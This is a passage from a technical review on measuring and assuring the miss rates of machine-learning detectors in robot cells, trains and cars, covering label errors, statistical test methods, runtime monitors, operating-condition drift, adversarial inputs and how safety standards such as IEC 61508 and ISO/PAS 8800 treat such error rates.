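### When the labels are wrong

Test results also depend on correct labels, and annotators make mistakes. Suppose the network misses one person in 10,000. If 0.3% of the labels mark a coat on a hook as a person, the network will seem to miss about 30 more in every 10,000. The measured miss rate is then about 0.3%, roughly thirty times the true rate, and almost all of it comes from the annotators' errors.

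Engineers can correct this by rechecking the few recorded misses. But checking only the misses cannot raise the measured error rate, and some label errors make the network look better than it is. The train network missed 20 people in 10,000. If annotators also overlooked half of those 20, because a dark coat in deep shadow is hard for them to see too, the test would show only ten misses. The problem is worse if annotators label by correcting the network's own suggestions.

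To find such cases, the engineers need a reliable source of correct answers that doesn't share the camera's weaknesses, such as a light barrier at the edge of the robot's zone. Before they claim a miss rate of 0.01%, they must show that fewer than 0.01% of people are both missed by the network and absent from the labels.

### Dividing the input space

Dong and colleagues estimate a classifier's error rate by dividing its inputs into boxes far smaller than any micro-ODD. In their example from Siemens Mobility, where each input is a point in a square, they proceed as follows:

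1. They measure the smallest distance between two points with different labels, which is 0.004013, and choose boxes with a side of 0.004. This gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 boxes, and they assume that all points in a box have the same correct label.
2. They estimate how often an input falls into each box by smoothing the recorded points into a continuous density.
3. They draw random points in each box and count how many the model gets wrong. If a box contains recorded data, these supply the correct label. If it is empty, the model's own majority vote does. A box with conflicting labels counts as entirely wrong.
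4. They multiply each box's error rate by its frequency of use and add up the results. They also combine the uncertainties of both estimates into an upper bound.

They applied this to the Siemens example and to two other artificial data sets, one with sparse training data and one with dense data.

| Data set | Error on test data | Estimated error rate | 97.5% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens example | 1.80% | 0.489% | 0.490% |
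| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.829% | 0.832% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.525% | 0.525% |

The bounds are very close to the estimates. They match the paper's formula only if the column labeled "variance" contains standard deviations. If it held variances, the bound for the Siemens example would be about 0.88%.

A larger problem is that all three bounds are below the error rate on the test data, by a factor of almost ten for the sparse data. The method assumes that the collected data are representative of operating conditions. If the test data are too, their error rate directly estimates the quantity being bounded, so something in the method must be wrong unless the test sets were very small.

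The empty boxes are a likely cause of the gap. If a misplaced border leaves a strip of the square with the wrong label, the model's majority vote is wrong in any empty box inside the strip, but the method counts it as correct and finds no errors there. This would also explain why the gap is largest for sparse data, which leave the most boxes empty. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the vote is a strong assumption where the model performs very badly, and suggest asking people to label such regions. They attribute the gap to the models' robustness against small changes in the input. A safety claim should rely on the higher test error until someone explains the difference.

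The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so the full method is impossible for pictures. Dong and colleagues instead compress each handwritten digit to 8 numbers and each small colour photograph to 16, and estimate frequencies in this compressed space. They then test small regions around randomly selected original pictures and calculate a weighted average. This adds the assumptions that the uncertainty comes mainly from selecting the regions and that errors in the estimated frequencies are negligible. They also assume throughout that the estimates for different regions are independent, which they admit is hard to justify.

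The picture version is most useful for comparing models. Dong and colleagues used a wheeled robot that recognizes traffic signs to compare normal training with adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered pictures to make a model more robust. Adversarial training lowered average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, and their estimates showed that it can harm reliability when accuracy falls this much.

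### Classes from inside the network

Peleska and colleagues calculated the sample size for a simple random test of their obstacle detector, but they reject that test. They argue that a network may distinguish pictures in ways that people don't, so a selection of obstacles that looks varied to people may not be independent for the network. They also want evidence that the tests have exercised all relevant parts of the network.

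Their alternative begins by analyzing the trained network mathematically to group pictures into classes. Two pictures belong to the same class if one can gradually change into the other without changing the network's result. The engineers then compare the results with the labels of the training and validation pictures to learn which classes contain missed obstacles.

They then draw random pictures in batches, each large enough to include every known class at least once. If a batch fails to do so, they increase the batch size and regroup the pictures. For each batch they calculate the share of missed obstacles. From w batches with an average share p̄ and a standard deviation σ between batches, they obtain the upper limit

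p̄ + t · σ / √w

where t comes from Student's t-distribution, which allows for the small number of batches. Pictures that might belong to a class nobody has found yet count as misses. In the earlier version by Gleirscher and colleagues, the engineers retrain the network and determine new classes if a substantial number of pictures fit none of the known ones.

Peleska and colleagues illustrate the method with invented inputs, because no public data set of real obstacles on railways was available. They assume ten types of obstacle, with at most two on the track at once, which gives 55 combinations. With three classes for each combination, there are 165 classes of missed obstacles and 165 of false alarms. If missed obstacles and false alarms each account for 2% of pictures, each class contains only about 0.012% of pictures.

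Gleirscher and colleagues give a formula for the average number of draws needed to see every class once. With these inputs, the result is about 53,000 pictures, and a batch of that size would still lack at least one class about four times in ten. A margin of 0.1 percentage points at 99.9% confidence would require nine such batches, or 474,000 pictures. The simple random test needs about 188,000 for the same margin at a 2% error rate. On these figures, accounting for the classes makes the test longer, but it lets testers know that every class was included.

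The objection to the simple test is only partly convincing. Whether a network misses an obstacle depends only on the picture, so if engineers draw demands independently from the operational profile, the misses are also independent, regardless of how the network works internally. The objection applies when people choose the obstacles by hand, as they probably must on a railway. But then the class-based test has the same problem, because it also assumes that pictures are selected at random from a representative set.

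Wiesbrock similarly objects that the method relies on complete and representative training and validation data, so it cannot detect bias or gaps in that data. He also doubts whether such classes can be meaningfully applied to more complex recognition systems.

### A probabilistic model of the ODD

Wiesbrock's own method, published in September 2026, tests the network without examining its internals. The engineers draw test cases at random from his ontology of the ODD, which gives the probability of every combination of factors. Combinatorial testing, a common method for ordinary software, is instead designed to cover many combinations with few tests, regardless of how often each combination occurs.

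A drawn test case starts as an abstract description, such as a fast train in light rain near a signal. A program then chooses a value within each range, so "fast", meaning 50 to 150 km/h, might become 87 km/h. The engineers turn the result into a realistic picture or simulation, run the detector on it and record whether it passes. They use the sample-size formulas to calculate in advance how many cases they need.

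The method makes its assumptions about the environment explicit, so a customer can check them before testing begins. It assumes that the ontology includes everything relevant, that the frequencies are right and that failure rates are equal within each class. How values are drawn from a range can also matter. If most fast trains run at 140 km/h, drawing speeds evenly between 50 and 150 km/h makes the test too easy. Wiesbrock's railway example also leaves out dependencies between road users, such as drivers slowing down as they approach a level crossing.

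The report gives no failure rate for a real detector. The AI-LOK research project used a rudimentary version of the method to generate tests for object detection on railways, and Wiesbrock cites earlier experiments in which even rough statistical models did significantly better than combinatorial tests. A thorough trial on a concrete AI system is planned next.

| | Dong and colleagues | Peleska and colleagues | Wiesbrock |
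|---|---|---|---|
| What they divide | The input space, into tiny boxes | Pictures, by the network's own behaviour | The ODD, by describable factors |
| Source of the frequencies | Recorded data, smoothed | Random draws from a picture collection | Statistics and expert knowledge |
| Source of the correct answers | Labels, or the model's vote in empty boxes | Labels | The description of each generated case |
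| Reported result | 0.49% estimated, 1.80% on test data | 367,702 pictures for the simple test, invented inputs for the class-based one | Sample-size formulas, no detector results |
| Most doubtful assumption | The model is usually right where data are missing | The picture collection represents operation | The modelled frequencies and generated pictures match reality |

A team that can record a few hundred real encounters at random can test a claimed rate of 1% in a single micro-ODD by counting misses, without any of these methods. Counting requires fewer assumptions and gives a bound that anyone can check. Wiesbrock's model becomes useful when the team must combine many cells or correct a test set with the wrong mix, and the classes of Peleska and colleagues could reveal parts of the network's behaviour that no test has reached. Neither can replace real encounters when the claimed rate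 is 0.01%, because the frequencies, pictures and labels would all have to be accurate enough to support a claim of one miss in 10,000.

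## How does the system know it is still inside the condition?

An error rate measured in dry daylight is useful only if the train stops relying on its detector when it starts to rain. Some limits of the operating condition are easy to enforce, and others are very hard.

The operator can impose some limits directly. In the robot cell, a fence determines where people can enter, fixed lamps provide the light, and the controller caps the arm's speed. A lamp can burn out, but engineers know how often lamps fail and can add a light sensor that stops the arm when the light fails.

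Ordinary sensors can check other limits. A train can measure rain, and satellite navigation can confirm that it is on an approved line. These limits must be given as numbers with units. For a self-parking car, *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) defines heavy rain as at least 0.77 centimetres per hour and low speed as less than 31 km/h.

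Only another learned model can check whether the system is still within the remaining limits. For example, no instrument measures whether the people on the track look like the people in the tests.

A written condition often mixes all of these. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) studies a network that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. The operating condition requires a runway with distinctive markings, an aircraft inside the approach cone of exactly one runway, an unobstructed view, and clear daylight. The rule-based monitor uses the aircraft's position and attitude to check only the approach cone, because the data set has no information about weather or lighting.

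### What gets past a monitor

Suppose a train's detector misses 0.2% of people inside its operating condition and 30% outside it, and 2% of demands fall outside. A monitor rejects 90% of the demands outside the condition and none of those inside. When the monitor rejects a demand, the train does not rely on the detector for it.

Out of 100,000 demands, 98,000 fall inside the condition. The monitor accepts all of them, and the detector misses 196 people. Of the 2,000 demands outside the condition, the monitor rejects 1,800 and accepts 200, and the detector misses 60 people in those 200. That makes 256 misses in 98,200 accepted demands, or about 0.26%. Demands from outside the condition account for nearly a quarter of the misses, although they make up only about one in 500 accepted demands.

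In general, the rate over accepted demands is

R = [(1 − w) r₀ + w (1 − d) r₁] / [(1 − w) + w (1 − d)]

where w is the share of demands outside the condition, d is the share of these that the monitor rejects, and r₀ and r₁ are the miss rates inside and outside. If the developers improve the detector only inside the condition, the outside demands soon dominate:

| Miss rate inside | Miss rate over accepted demands | Share of misses from outside |
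|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.26% | 23% |
| 0.1% | 0.16% | 38% |
| 0.02% | 0.08% | 75% |
| 0% | 0.06% | 100% |

Even a detector that is perfect inside the condition can't get the overall rate below 0.06%. That floor depends almost entirely on w(1 − d)r₁, the share of demands that are outside the condition, get past the monitor and produce a miss. A monitor that rejects 99% of demands outside the condition would lower the floor to 0.006%.

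The 30% is the least certain number in this calculation, because nobody can draw a representative sample of everything outside a condition. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues therefore assume that the model fails on every outside demand (*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, 2022). In the train example, this assumption raises the overall rate from 0.26% to 0.40%, and half of the misses then come from outside the condition.

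Kläs and colleagues apply their method to a stop-sign detector for German roads. The detector may miss at most 0.2% of stop signs without giving a warning. They assume that 0.05% of demands fall outside its scope, for example because the car has crossed into France or because stop signs have a new design. If all of these count as misses, about 0.15% remains for misses inside the scope. They then suppose that half of the out-of-scope demands occur abroad and that a GPS check catches 99% of those. The check would raise the allowance for misses inside the scope to about 0.175%.

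False alarms, which the train example left out, can also be a problem. If the monitor wrongly rejected 5% of the demands inside the condition, that would add 4,900 false alarms to the 1,800 demands it correctly rejects. Almost three in four rejections would be false alarms, and the operator might be tempted to switch the monitor off.

### How learned monitors work

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector looks for inputs that differ from the training data. For a simple detector, Dario and colleagues measure the brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges in every training picture, and fit a probability distribution to each property. In operation, the detector rejects any picture for which at least one of these values is extreme, such as a brightness in the outermost 1% of the distribution. Other detectors compare the network's internal features, the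 numbers it computes on the way to its answer, with those recorded in training.

The network can get an unfamiliar input right. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, distinguish inputs outside the ODD from gaps inside it, where the training data were too sparse or the model failed to learn something in the data. In their example of a traffic-sign detector for Europe, a Chinese sign is outside the ODD, while a rare European sign is inside it but may still be a gap. Dario and colleagues add monitors that check the network's own features or output for signs of failure. They call inputs that the network gets wrong "out of model scope".

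An uncertainty wrapper, developed at Fraunhofer IESE, estimates the probability of an error in the current situation instead of only accepting or rejecting the input. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) separates three sources of uncertainty: the fit of the model, the quality of the input, and the possibility that the system is outside its scope. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) explains that a decision tree uses factors related to input quality to divide the scope into areas of similar uncertainty, each with its own estimate. A separate scope model estimates the probability that the system is outside its scope, for instance from its GPS position.

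Suppose the current area has an error rate of 0.2% and the scope model gives a 1% probability that the system is outside the scope. If every demand outside the scope counts as an error, the combined probability of error is 0.99 × 0.2% + 1%, or about 1.2%. The areas of the tree are much like micro-ODDs, so they need the same evidence of homogeneity. Their boundaries are hard, so a slight increase in rain can make the estimate jump.

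Engineers can check a wrapper by comparing its estimated error probabilities with the errors that occur. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) does this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimated probability and the outcome (1 for an error, 0 otherwise). Part of the score measures how far the estimates depart from the observed error rates. The paper separately reports how much of that departure comes from estimates that are too low, which are the dangerous ones.

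A Bayesian network is useful when the system can't observe the condition directly. It is a diagram of variables, such as rain, fog, light and speed. Each variable has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that influence it. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance derive the diagram from an analysis of how hazards arise. Experts estimate the initial probabilities, and data from operation or simulation can refine them. While the car drives, the system enters the current sensor readings and calculates how far the detector can be trusted.

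For example, if the readings leave a 20% probability that a train is in a rainy night and an 80% probability that it is in dry daylight, miss rates of 8% and 0.2% in those conditions give an expected miss rate of about 1.8%. The accuracy of this estimate depends on the tables and boundaries used to calculate it. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance used a decision tree to learn refined boundaries from simulations, but two of their published rules conflict. Under the same limits on light, fog and sun angle, one rule excludes all speeds above about 44 km/h, while the other allows speeds above about 57 km/h if there is less than 1.84 centimetres of rain per hour.

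A system could also weaken its safety claim as conditions change, instead of treating the boundary as absolute. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) calculate a guarantee for the whole system from ranges of possible perception errors, and adapt it to the conditions met in use. So far they have evaluated this on a synthetic model and on mountain car, a standard toy problem in which a car must climb out of a valley.

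### How often do monitors miss?

Dario and colleagues tested three monitors on 2,212 synthetic runway images that were not used to train the network. The last column of the table is calculated from their results.

| Monitor | Wrong and accepted | Right but rejected | Error rate among accepted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Approach cone | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Out-of-distribution | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
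| Internal features | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors halve the share of pictures that are both wrong and accepted, mostly by rejecting 41% of all pictures. Rejecting the same number at random would have reduced the share to 12.0%. An error rate claimed over accepted pictures would fall only from 20.2% to 17.7%.

The base rate is high partly because the test used a small network and a strict criterion for a correct result. Dario and colleagues also chose a simple OOD detector for illustration. They conclude that the monitors reject too many good pictures to be used in safety-critical systems.

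They also tested pictures with artificial damage. The OOD detector rejected every picture with medium or strong defocus blur, but did much worse on "frosted blur". At medium strength, the network was wrong on 38.6% of these pictures, and the detector caught only about a sixth of the errors. The error rate among accepted pictures was slightly higher, about 41%, because the network was wrong less often on the rejected ones.

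Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tested monitors for a person detector on everyday photographs. Without a monitor, the detector found 64.3% of the people. They set each monitor to reject 5% of the photographs in which the detector had found everyone. With three standard OOD methods, the detector found only slightly more of the people in the accepted photographs, between 65.1% and 65.5%. The photographs were of the same kind as the training data, so those in which the detector missed someone usually didn't look unfamiliar.

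The paper's own monitor learns from labelled examples of the detector's failures. It combines the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision model, and compares the result with DINO's description of the same photograph. A large difference suggests that the detector has missed someone. The monitor raised the share of people found in accepted photographs to 84.5%.

The advantage was much smaller on unfamiliar kinds of pictures. In rain, snow and fog, the share rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. Averaged over six kinds of pictures, including cartoons and sketches, it rose from 29.1% to 34.2%. The paper's conclusion gives a figure of about 85% for unfamiliar pictures too, which contradicts its results.

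If a monitor predicts errors this well within a condition, the condition is not homogeneous, so engineers should measure the error rate over the demands that the monitor accepts.

In October 2024, NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance system. It concerns the monitor that should detect when poor visibility impairs the system and warn the driver. NHTSA's summary lists nine incidents, one of them fatal, and Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* gives sun glare, fog and dust as examples of poor visibility. NHTSA has since upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which often precedes a recall. The nine incidents don't give a rate of missed detections because the summary doesn't include how often the monitor worked.

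### Who monitors the monitor?

A learned monitor also makes errors, but inside the condition engineers can account for them without adding further monitors to check it. They treat the detector and its monitor as one fixed system, count the demands on which the detector misses someone and the monitor raises no alarm, and use the same sample-size formulas as before.

Outside the condition, counting test results works only for situations that the engineers can name and stage. If the monitor rejects all 29 independent test demands in fog, they can claim with 95% confidence that it rejects at least 90% of demands in similar fog, but they learn nothing about how it handles dust or a low sun.

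Kläs and colleagues argue that nobody can currently justify a detection rate for advanced out-of-scope detectors. Engineers have a representative sample of demands inside the scope but not outside it, so they can measure how often such a detector raises a false alarm but not how often it misses a real departure. Kläs and colleagues recommend using these detectors as a last line of defence but question including them in the calculation. A GPS check is different because a national border is well defined and engineers can estimate how reliably the car locates itself.

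If the train's learned monitor gets no credit and every demand outside the condition counts as a miss, the overall miss rate is 0.98 × 0.2% + 2%, or about 2.2%. To claim 0.26% on these terms, the engineers would have to show that no more than about 0.06% of demands fall outside the condition, and they would need fences, fixed lamps, timetables and simple sensors to achieve that. The regress therefore ends at limits that the system can enforce without another learned judgement.

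Engineers who give the monitor credit have to consider whether it fails on the same demands as the detector. The rate of 0.26% rests on the assumption that the demands the monitor accepts from outside the condition are no harder than those it rejects. If the detector misses 60% of the accepted ones instead of 30%, the overall rate rises to 0.32%. The frosted-blur results show that a monitor can accept the harder pictures and reject the easier ones.

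### When conditions change

The error rate of a frozen network can still change if the demands, the correct answers or the sensors change. Hodge and colleagues give examples such as cameras that start to produce blurred images and worn mountings that increase vibration. They also describe a robot that switches from cleaning a hospital to delivering medicine, and so encounters a different mix of situations in the same building. In the factory, a new supplier of work clothes could also change the mix.

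Kläs and colleagues treat the share of demands outside the scope as growing over time, so a claimed error rate should have an expiry date. Suppose this share starts at 0.02% for the train and grows by 0.02 percentage points a year. If every demand outside the scope counts as a miss, a claimed error rate of 0.26% expires after two years, when the share reaches 0.06%.

To keep the rate valid in the meantime, engineers have to freeze everything that turns a scene into a decision, including the network's weights, the decision threshold, the image processing, the camera's type and position, and the monitor and its own threshold. Zimmermann and colleagues, for example, trained their monitor on the internal features of one detector, so replacing that detector would invalidate the monitor.

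Not every change requires the same response:

| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| New weights, threshold or image processing | Measure the error rate again |
| A different type of camera, or a new position | Measure the error rate again |
| Dirt or wear on the same camera | Clean or repair it, and measure again if its pictures remain worse than in the tests |
| A new monitor or monitor threshold | Measure the rate over accepted demands again |
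| A different mix of situations with known error rates | Recalculate the overall rate with the new mix |
| A new kind of clothing, vehicle or task | Exclude it or test it before relying on the network |

After a software update, engineers can replay old recordings through the new network if the camera is unchanged and the developers did not use those recordings to train the network or choose between versions. If the update also changes how the machine behaves, people may react differently, so the engineers need new recordings.

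Counting misses is a slow way to notice change. Suppose the robot cell has 1,000 entries a month and a light barrier reveals every miss. At a miss rate of 0.2%, the engineers expect two misses a month. An alarm set at five or more misses would go off falsely in about one month in twenty, but if the miss rate doubled, it would still go off in only about 37% of months. The inputs provide more information. If the share of entries the monitor rejects rises from 5% to 8%, rejections go from about 50 to 80 a month, which would hardly ever happen by chance. The engineers should therefore record the lighting, the mix of situations and the monitor's rejections, as well as the misses.

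They should also repeat the measurement on a schedule, because some changes don't show up in these records. *Towards Continuous Safety Assurance for Autonomous Systems* (2022), from a German project on a driverless regional train, proposes that a system should detect when it may be exposed to an unknown hazard, respond safely at once, and start a redesign. The immediate response protects people while the engineers find out whether the old error rate still applies.

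### Deliberate attacks

An attacker can stay inside the condition and still present an input known to make the network fail, for instance by walking into the robot cell in a coat whose pattern makes the network miss the wearer every time. The light, place and posture all satisfy the condition, and the measured rate of 0.2% may still be correct for everyone else.

More testing wouldn't solve this problem. A picture that would occur once in a billion ordinary demands barely affects the error rate, but an attacker needs only that picture. Engineers can't just add the frequency of attacks to the calculation, because attackers may do nothing for years and then target every machine with the same network on one day. An attacker can also look for an input that defeats two redundant detectors at once, so engineers can no longer multiply the detectors' miss rates.

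Monitors offer limited protection against adversarial attacks, which alter an input so slightly that people don't notice. A monitor that checks brightness or saturation is unlikely to reject such an image. Dario and colleagues class these attacks as errors inside the training distribution. They expect monitors of the network's internal features to help, but their experiments don't include attacks. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that an alteration designed to fool both the detector and DINO could get past their monitor. Engineers therefore need separate security measures, such as controlling who can enter the cell and protecting the connection between the camera and the computer.

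People can also exploit a weakness without wanting to cause an accident. If workers discover that the arm keeps moving when they walk close behind the pallets, some may take that route to save time. The miss rate then rises because more people walk where the network fails, even though every entry still meets the written condition.

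## Do safety standards and real projects accept such an error rate?

The main safety standards for trains, cars and industrial machines set no permitted error rate for a trained model. Research projects use error rates anyway, as targets and in hazard calculations, and have to fit them into rules written for relays and conventional software.

### Failure rates for hardware, process for software

IEC 61508 is the basic international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic control systems, and ISO 26262 adapts it to cars. Both set numerical targets for random hardware failures. If 1,000 relays of one type have run for years, engineers can estimate from their record how often the next 1,000 will fail, because they wear out in the same way.

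Kläs and colleagues explain that the standards set no probability targets for software because its failures are systematic. Software doesn't wear out, and once developers find and fix a bug, the old failure count no longer describes the program. The standards therefore prescribe written requirements, reviews and tests, which become stricter as the risk increases. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, describe the intended result as a predictable system, in which these measures make systematic failures negligible and random failures are rare enough.

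IEC 61508 expresses "rare enough" in four safety integrity levels (SILs):

| SIL | Probability of failure on demand (PFD) | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The probabilities apply to functions that the system needs at most once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, and the hourly rates apply to functions that it needs more often. The hourly rates apply to the person detector in the robot cell, and its one miss in 1,000 hours is 100 times the limit for SIL 1. Its PFD of 1% would meet SIL 1 if the probabilities applied. The detector reaches SIL 1 only when combined with the independent laser scanner, because both miss a person at the same time once in a million hours.

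The process for conventional software also works badly for a trained network, for three reasons that Thomas and Conrad summarize from earlier research. Developers can't trace a requirement to particular weights, and reviewers can't check a network by reading it. The share of the code that tests execute, the usual measure of their completeness, becomes meaningless because a single randomly chosen picture can run most of a network's code. Tests on labelled data still work, so a measured error rate has to replace some of the evidence the process would normally supply.

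### What the standards contain about trained models

Fraunhofer IKS's *Uncertainty in ML safety assurance* (2023) gives the traditional definition of functional safety, which covers only hazards "caused by malfunctioning behaviour" of electrical and electronic systems. A network that misses a crouching worker may be running exactly as built, in which case the definition doesn't cover the hazard. For cars, ISO 21448 covers functions that work as designed but are not good enough. The term "triggering condition" comes from this standard. Under ISO 21448, manufacturers set their own criteria for how much of the remaining risk is acceptable.

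ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both car standards to artificial intelligence. According to Thomas and Conrad, it addresses risks from three sources: insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors. A missed pedestrian fits most naturally under insufficient outputs, not hardware errors. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, report that ISO/PAS 8800 describes how to develop an assurance argument but specifies no AI safety requirements that a system must meet. A manufacturer can therefore include an error rate in the argument, but must choose and defend the limit.

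ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers functional safety and artificial intelligence across industries. It is a technical report, which informs readers but sets no requirements. Its planned successor, TS 22440, is a technical specification and could set them. Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, call TS 22440 the most promising upcoming standard for their field, but it was still under development in April 2026. Until it appears, they write, the machinery standards mainly hold AI to the same requirements as conventional software and give little guidance on suitable models or metrics.

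Railway standards contain even less. EN 50716, the 2023 standard for railway software, describes the challenges of AI only in general terms in an annex. ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, comes closest to accepting an error rate. Gleirscher and colleagues report that the standard allows engineers to include the remaining systematic failures of imperfect machine learning in their failure model. But UL 4600 provides no numerical requirements tied to SILs, and Braband and Schäbe, who read a draft, found that it covers what to argue but not how to argue it.

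IEC 61508 marks artificial intelligence as "not recommended" for SIL 2 to SIL 4. Braband and Schäbe point out that this entry concerns AI that corrects faults in a running control system, which would make the system unpredictable. A network that detects people is part of the intended function and doesn't react to faults, so they don't take the entry to rule out such a network.

### A share of the random-failure budget

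Braband works for Siemens Mobility, which builds trains and signalling systems, and Schäbe works for TÜV Rheinland, which assesses technical safety. They propose that engineers determine a function's safety integrity level (SIL) in the usual way, whether or not the function uses AI. The SIL sets an allowance for dangerous random failures, and the engineers would reserve part of it for the trained model's errors.

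Their example is a classifier that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single measured number. For "left" objects, this number follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean m and standard deviation σ. The classifier calls an object "left" if its number is at most z. If calling a "left" object "right" is the dangerous mistake, its probability is

α = 1 − Φ((z − m)/σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed number is less than x standard deviations above its mean.

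For SIL 1, the PFD must not exceed 0.1. Braband and Schäbe give 0.05 to the hardware and 0.05 to the classifier. The engineers don't know m and σ exactly, because they estimate both from a sample, so they replace each with a pessimistic upper bound. Each bound has a probability γ of being too low. The classifier's share of the budget has to cover both the mistakes and this doubt:

0.05 = α + 2γ = 0.025 + 2 × 0.0125

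If the engineers knew the mean m and standard deviation σ, they could set z to m + 1.96σ. If they have only a sample of 100 "left" objects with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the upper bounds on m and σ are about 0.23 and 1.19, so z has to be at least 0.23 + 1.96 × 1.19, or about 2.56. This higher z makes the classifier call more "right" objects "left".

The errors counted in α are spread over the demands on every machine. But if a bound is too low, every copy of the classifier makes too many errors, as with the hundred factories that all bought the same detector. The budget therefore adds the uncertainty about the error frequency to the frequency itself, and only the frequency resembles the failures of worn relays.

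The method also depends on knowing the shape of the distribution, which nobody knows for camera pictures. For SIL 4, where the total PFD must stay below 0.0001, the same split leaves 0.000025 for α and puts z more than four standard deviations above the mean, even before any allowance for estimation. A sample of 100 objects provides almost no information about values that far out, so the result depends on assuming a bell curve. Braband and Schäbe call their example academic for this reason.

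They therefore want the assessor to analyse the model in depth, and suggest restricting critical applications to types of model simple enough to analyse this way. Relying on a record of use instead would take 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4, or about 340 and 34,000 years for a single machine. The only ways they see to avoid the extensive assessment are to use the AI where its errors can't hurt anyone, or to add a simple conventional system that has the required SIL, checks every dangerous decision and can block it.

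### Do the errors remain systematic?

Braband and Schäbe give a weak reason for calling the errors random. They argue that a model's later decisions are random because its parameters come from a random sample, but that randomness ends when the developers freeze the network. The budget therefore has to be justified by the unpredictability of the demands.

Zeller and Schnitzer, who work at Siemens, say that AI introduces new sources of systematic failures. IEC 61508 defines a systematic failure as one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause". In *Failure Modes in ML*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, one participant applies this definition to machine learning. He or she names the learning process, the environment and the data as the cause, but thinks it is too early to dismiss the failures as ordinary software failures. Another participant doubts that the relation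 is deterministic, because nobody can determine the effect of rounding errors in trillions of calculations. Rounding might decide a borderline case, but it hardly explains why a network repeatedly fails to detect people who crouch.

Calling the errors systematic has a practical benefit, because developers usually respond to a systematic failure by finding its cause and removing it. Debugging can't stop a relay from wearing out, but developers can collect more pictures of crouching people if their detector misses them. If a manufacturer may count the misses as random failures instead, it can sell a detector with a known weakness as long as the total random-failure rate stays below the limit.

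Kläs and colleagues accept that the errors are systematic and still want to give them a probability. They point out that some systematic faults remain in any real system and add to its failure rate. Leaving them out of the calculation treats their contribution as zero, which may be tolerable for carefully developed conventional software but is wrong for a detector that misses one person in a hundred. Engineers should therefore forecast how often the remaining faults will cause failures. Kläs and colleagues consider this especially reasonable for trained models, because such faults are likely to remain and good methods exist for estimating how often they become active.

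They divide the safety argument into two branches so that manufacturers don't stop improving a system once it meets the limit. One branch shows that the probability of failure meets the target, which engineers derive from the acceptable risk of the whole function. The other shows that the developers have avoided and removed faults as far as is reasonably practicable. Their example is a warning against a minor operator error that people have always tolerated without a warning. Even an unreliable warning would be better than none, so the numerical target could be very lenient, and only the second branch would give the developers a reason to do better.

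This position is more convincing than either side's simpler version because it keeps the duty to remove causes of failure and also includes the failures that remain. It also means the budget covers all dangerous failures, not only random ones.

### The 1% objective in safe.trAIn

The safe.trAIn project ran from January 2022 to March 2025 and studied obstacle detection for a driverless regional train. Thomas and Conrad explain the project's 1% PFD objective using the European rules for railway risk assessment, which allow three ways to justify a level of risk.

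No accepted code of practice exists for safety-critical machine learning, but an operator can compare the new system with an existing one. Driverless metros are a poor comparison because they run on protected tracks. Human drivers are a better one, but nobody has measured their performance well. The simple assumption that a driver makes one error in 1,000 hours would lead to comparatively demanding objectives for the detector. But Thomas and Conrad cite recent studies in which drivers could avoid only 30% of collisions even in good visibility, because they had little chance to spot an obstacle and react in time.

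The third way is to estimate the risk explicitly from the severity and frequency of accidents. A 2023 analysis by Braband and others did this for selected driving functions and arrived at SIL 1 for some and, in exceptional cases, SIL 3. Thomas and Conrad attribute the 1% to "additional considerations" that extend this analysis. The figure lies on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2 in the PFD column, but an outsider can't check how it follows from the risk without seeing those considerations. Thomas and Conrad also note that published analyses of such objectives partly disagree.

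Judging by the 30%, a low miss rate would probably prevent only some collisions. If someone steps onto the track within the train's braking distance, even a perfect detector can't stop the train in time. The objective therefore limits how often the detector fails, but the number of people hit also depends on many other factors.

The project did not derive thresholds for its metrics from the 1%. Weiß and colleagues report that, without thresholds, the team could judge only qualitatively how the metrics contributed to the safety case. They expect a quantitative judgement to become possible once someone derives thresholds or safety targets for a real system. They also found no established way to decide how many metrics are enough to demonstrate a property, and the existing standards were too abstract to help.

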